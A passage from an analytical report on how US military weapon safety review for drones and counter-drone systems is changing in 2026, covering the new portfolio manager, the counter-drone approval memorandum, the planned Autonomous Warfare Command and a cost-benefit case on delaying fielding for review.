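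Rapid modification is a bigger problem for the boards. The Department of Defense wants front-line troops to be able to change drones within 24 hours and engineers to retrain their software models nightly. A board that approves a design may know nothing about the next day's version. A cybersecurity check can show that an update is authentic, but not that the drone will still recognise a friendly truck. If 100 drones each made 10 test flights overnight without a failure, engineers could rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

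The Pentagon's list of approved drones, known as the Blue List, cannot fill this gap because its checks largely cover supply chains, cybersecurity and performance. A drone on the list may be a sound purchase, but a unit that wants to arm it still needs to go through the weapon safety board.

### The new portfolio manager

Hegseth created a single office for unmanned systems on 29 June 2026. Its head, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, oversees most programs for small and medium drones, drone boats, ground robots and counter-drone weapons, and reports to the deputy secretary. Scanlon noted that major programs such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 stay with the services.

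*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses for the Department of Defense), directs the manager to "review, revise, and establish safety certification standards" for the whole portfolio. This could affect safety review more than any other change in 2026. The memorandum does not itself change any standard. It has no provision on MIL-STD-882E or the weapon safety boards, so the existing reviews appear to continue until the manager changes them.

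The manager also decides whether programs advance, oversees operational tests, judges when a system is ready for mass production and can halt fielding. Concentrating these powers could help, because one official could stop a dangerous drone without persuading each service. However, the memorandum also tells the rest of the department that "Speed of execution is paramount", and the manager has to report regularly on production milestones. Because the manager also controls the safety standard, a manager who is behind schedule could easily relax it to catch up.

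It is also unclear who accepts a High risk. That decision normally belongs to a service's top acquisition official, but the Pentagon's portfolio manager now takes precedence over that official on these programs. In August, the Department of the Navy (2026) created its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, who is meant to work with the Pentagon's. A drone-boat program could therefore have two senior managers who each assume that the other has signed the risk acceptance.

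### The counter-drone memorandum and the planned command

Hegseth directly changed safety review in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons dated 28 September 2026. This matters for unmanned systems because some counter-drone weapons are drones. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. If they have not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

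Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a task force will keep shared hazard assessments and approved safeguards for these reviews. This should save time without reducing safety. For example, if the Army has already shown that a launcher survives a two-metre drop, the Air Force would learn little from repeating the test.

It is hard to decide what counts as a material change. An interceptor that is safe on a desert range may be dangerous beside a ship's radar or above a town, where its debris could hit houses. These are different uses, so a new review seems to be allowed. Software updates are harder to classify because engineers often cannot tell whether an update creates a new risk until they have done much of the review. It would be safer to treat any change to arming, targeting or the lost-link response as material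 until someone shows that it is not.

A corrected version followed on 5 November. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections described in the article affect legal advice and the routing of legal reviews, but do not change the rules on weapons safety.

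The reported rules require a written rationale and a report to the task force only when someone refuses, so a reviewer with doubts may find it easier to approve. Recording the consequences of a refusal is reasonable, since delay can kill. Requiring the same short record for an approval, with the name of the person who accepted the risk, would remove that bias with little extra work.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, so it has not changed safety review. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's first working capability. Officials plan to discuss its authority over acquisition with Congress by the end of 2026, and the secretary may delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. None of the reported milestones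 concerns safety review. If the command gains the power to buy weapons, somebody will have to decide whether it can also accept their risks.

### Whether review costs lives

The argument for speed is that soldiers who lack a useful weapon can die while officials study it. The Department of Defense stated in July 2025 that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that adversaries were making millions of drones, and that American units lacked the small armed drones they needed. It concluded that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". In Senate testimony, West, whom Hegseth later chose to lead the work on the new command, proposed training senior officers to overcome a culture of risk aversion.

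These facts show that armies need drones quickly, but not that safety review delays them. The September memorandum lists weapons safety as one of four barriers, alongside cybersecurity approval, radio frequencies and legal review. If frequency approval takes six months and a simultaneous safety review takes two, abolishing the safety review saves no time. The Pentagon has not published how many months safety reviews added or how many people died in that time.

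The reply is that early safety work avoids redesign later. According to the 2007 guide, most of the benefit comes before formal design begins. The 2021 guide adds that problems found after fielding usually lead to new procedures, which often make the system less useful. Engineers have good reasons to believe this, since a second relay might cost $40 while a robot is still on the drawing board and $2,000 once a crew has to recall the robot and open it up. But safety specialists wrote both guides, which give no data on cost or delay either.

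Accidents are somewhat better evidence. The drone-boat accidents in California interrupted training and a contract, and the Lohatla accident led to calls for a redesign and new tests of the guns. Each accident caused delays as well as direct damage, and gave troops a reason to distrust the machine when it returned. These cases do not show how often a review would have found the fault beforehand.

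A rough comparison shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a weapon would save *L* lives a month, a review would delay it by *t* months, and there is a probability *p* that the review would find a fault that would otherwise kill *H* people. Waiting saves lives on balance if:

pH > Lt

A one-month review with a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill five people saves 0.5 lives on average. For a unit under daily drone attack, where the weapon would save two lives a month, waiting for the review is a mistake. At a quiet base where the weapon would save one life in ten years, a one-month delay would lose less than 0.01 lives on average, so skipping the review is hard to defend.

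Both sides of the inequality are guesses, and an official in a hurry will tend to underestimate *p*. Still, the inequality supports interim approval in combat more than it supports a single deadline for every base. An interim approval can also limit the harm from a hidden fault, for instance by allowing only 20 weapons at one site while the review continues.

The argument about redesign is weaker for cheap drones. If the army buys a new batch every few months, it can often correct a fault in the next batch instead of recalling the last. That works for a poor motor mount, which may destroy a few drones, but not for a warhead that can explode in its crate. The same fuze and release device may go into many batches. Those parts change slowly enough for a board to examine them thoroughly while the rest of the drone keeps changing.
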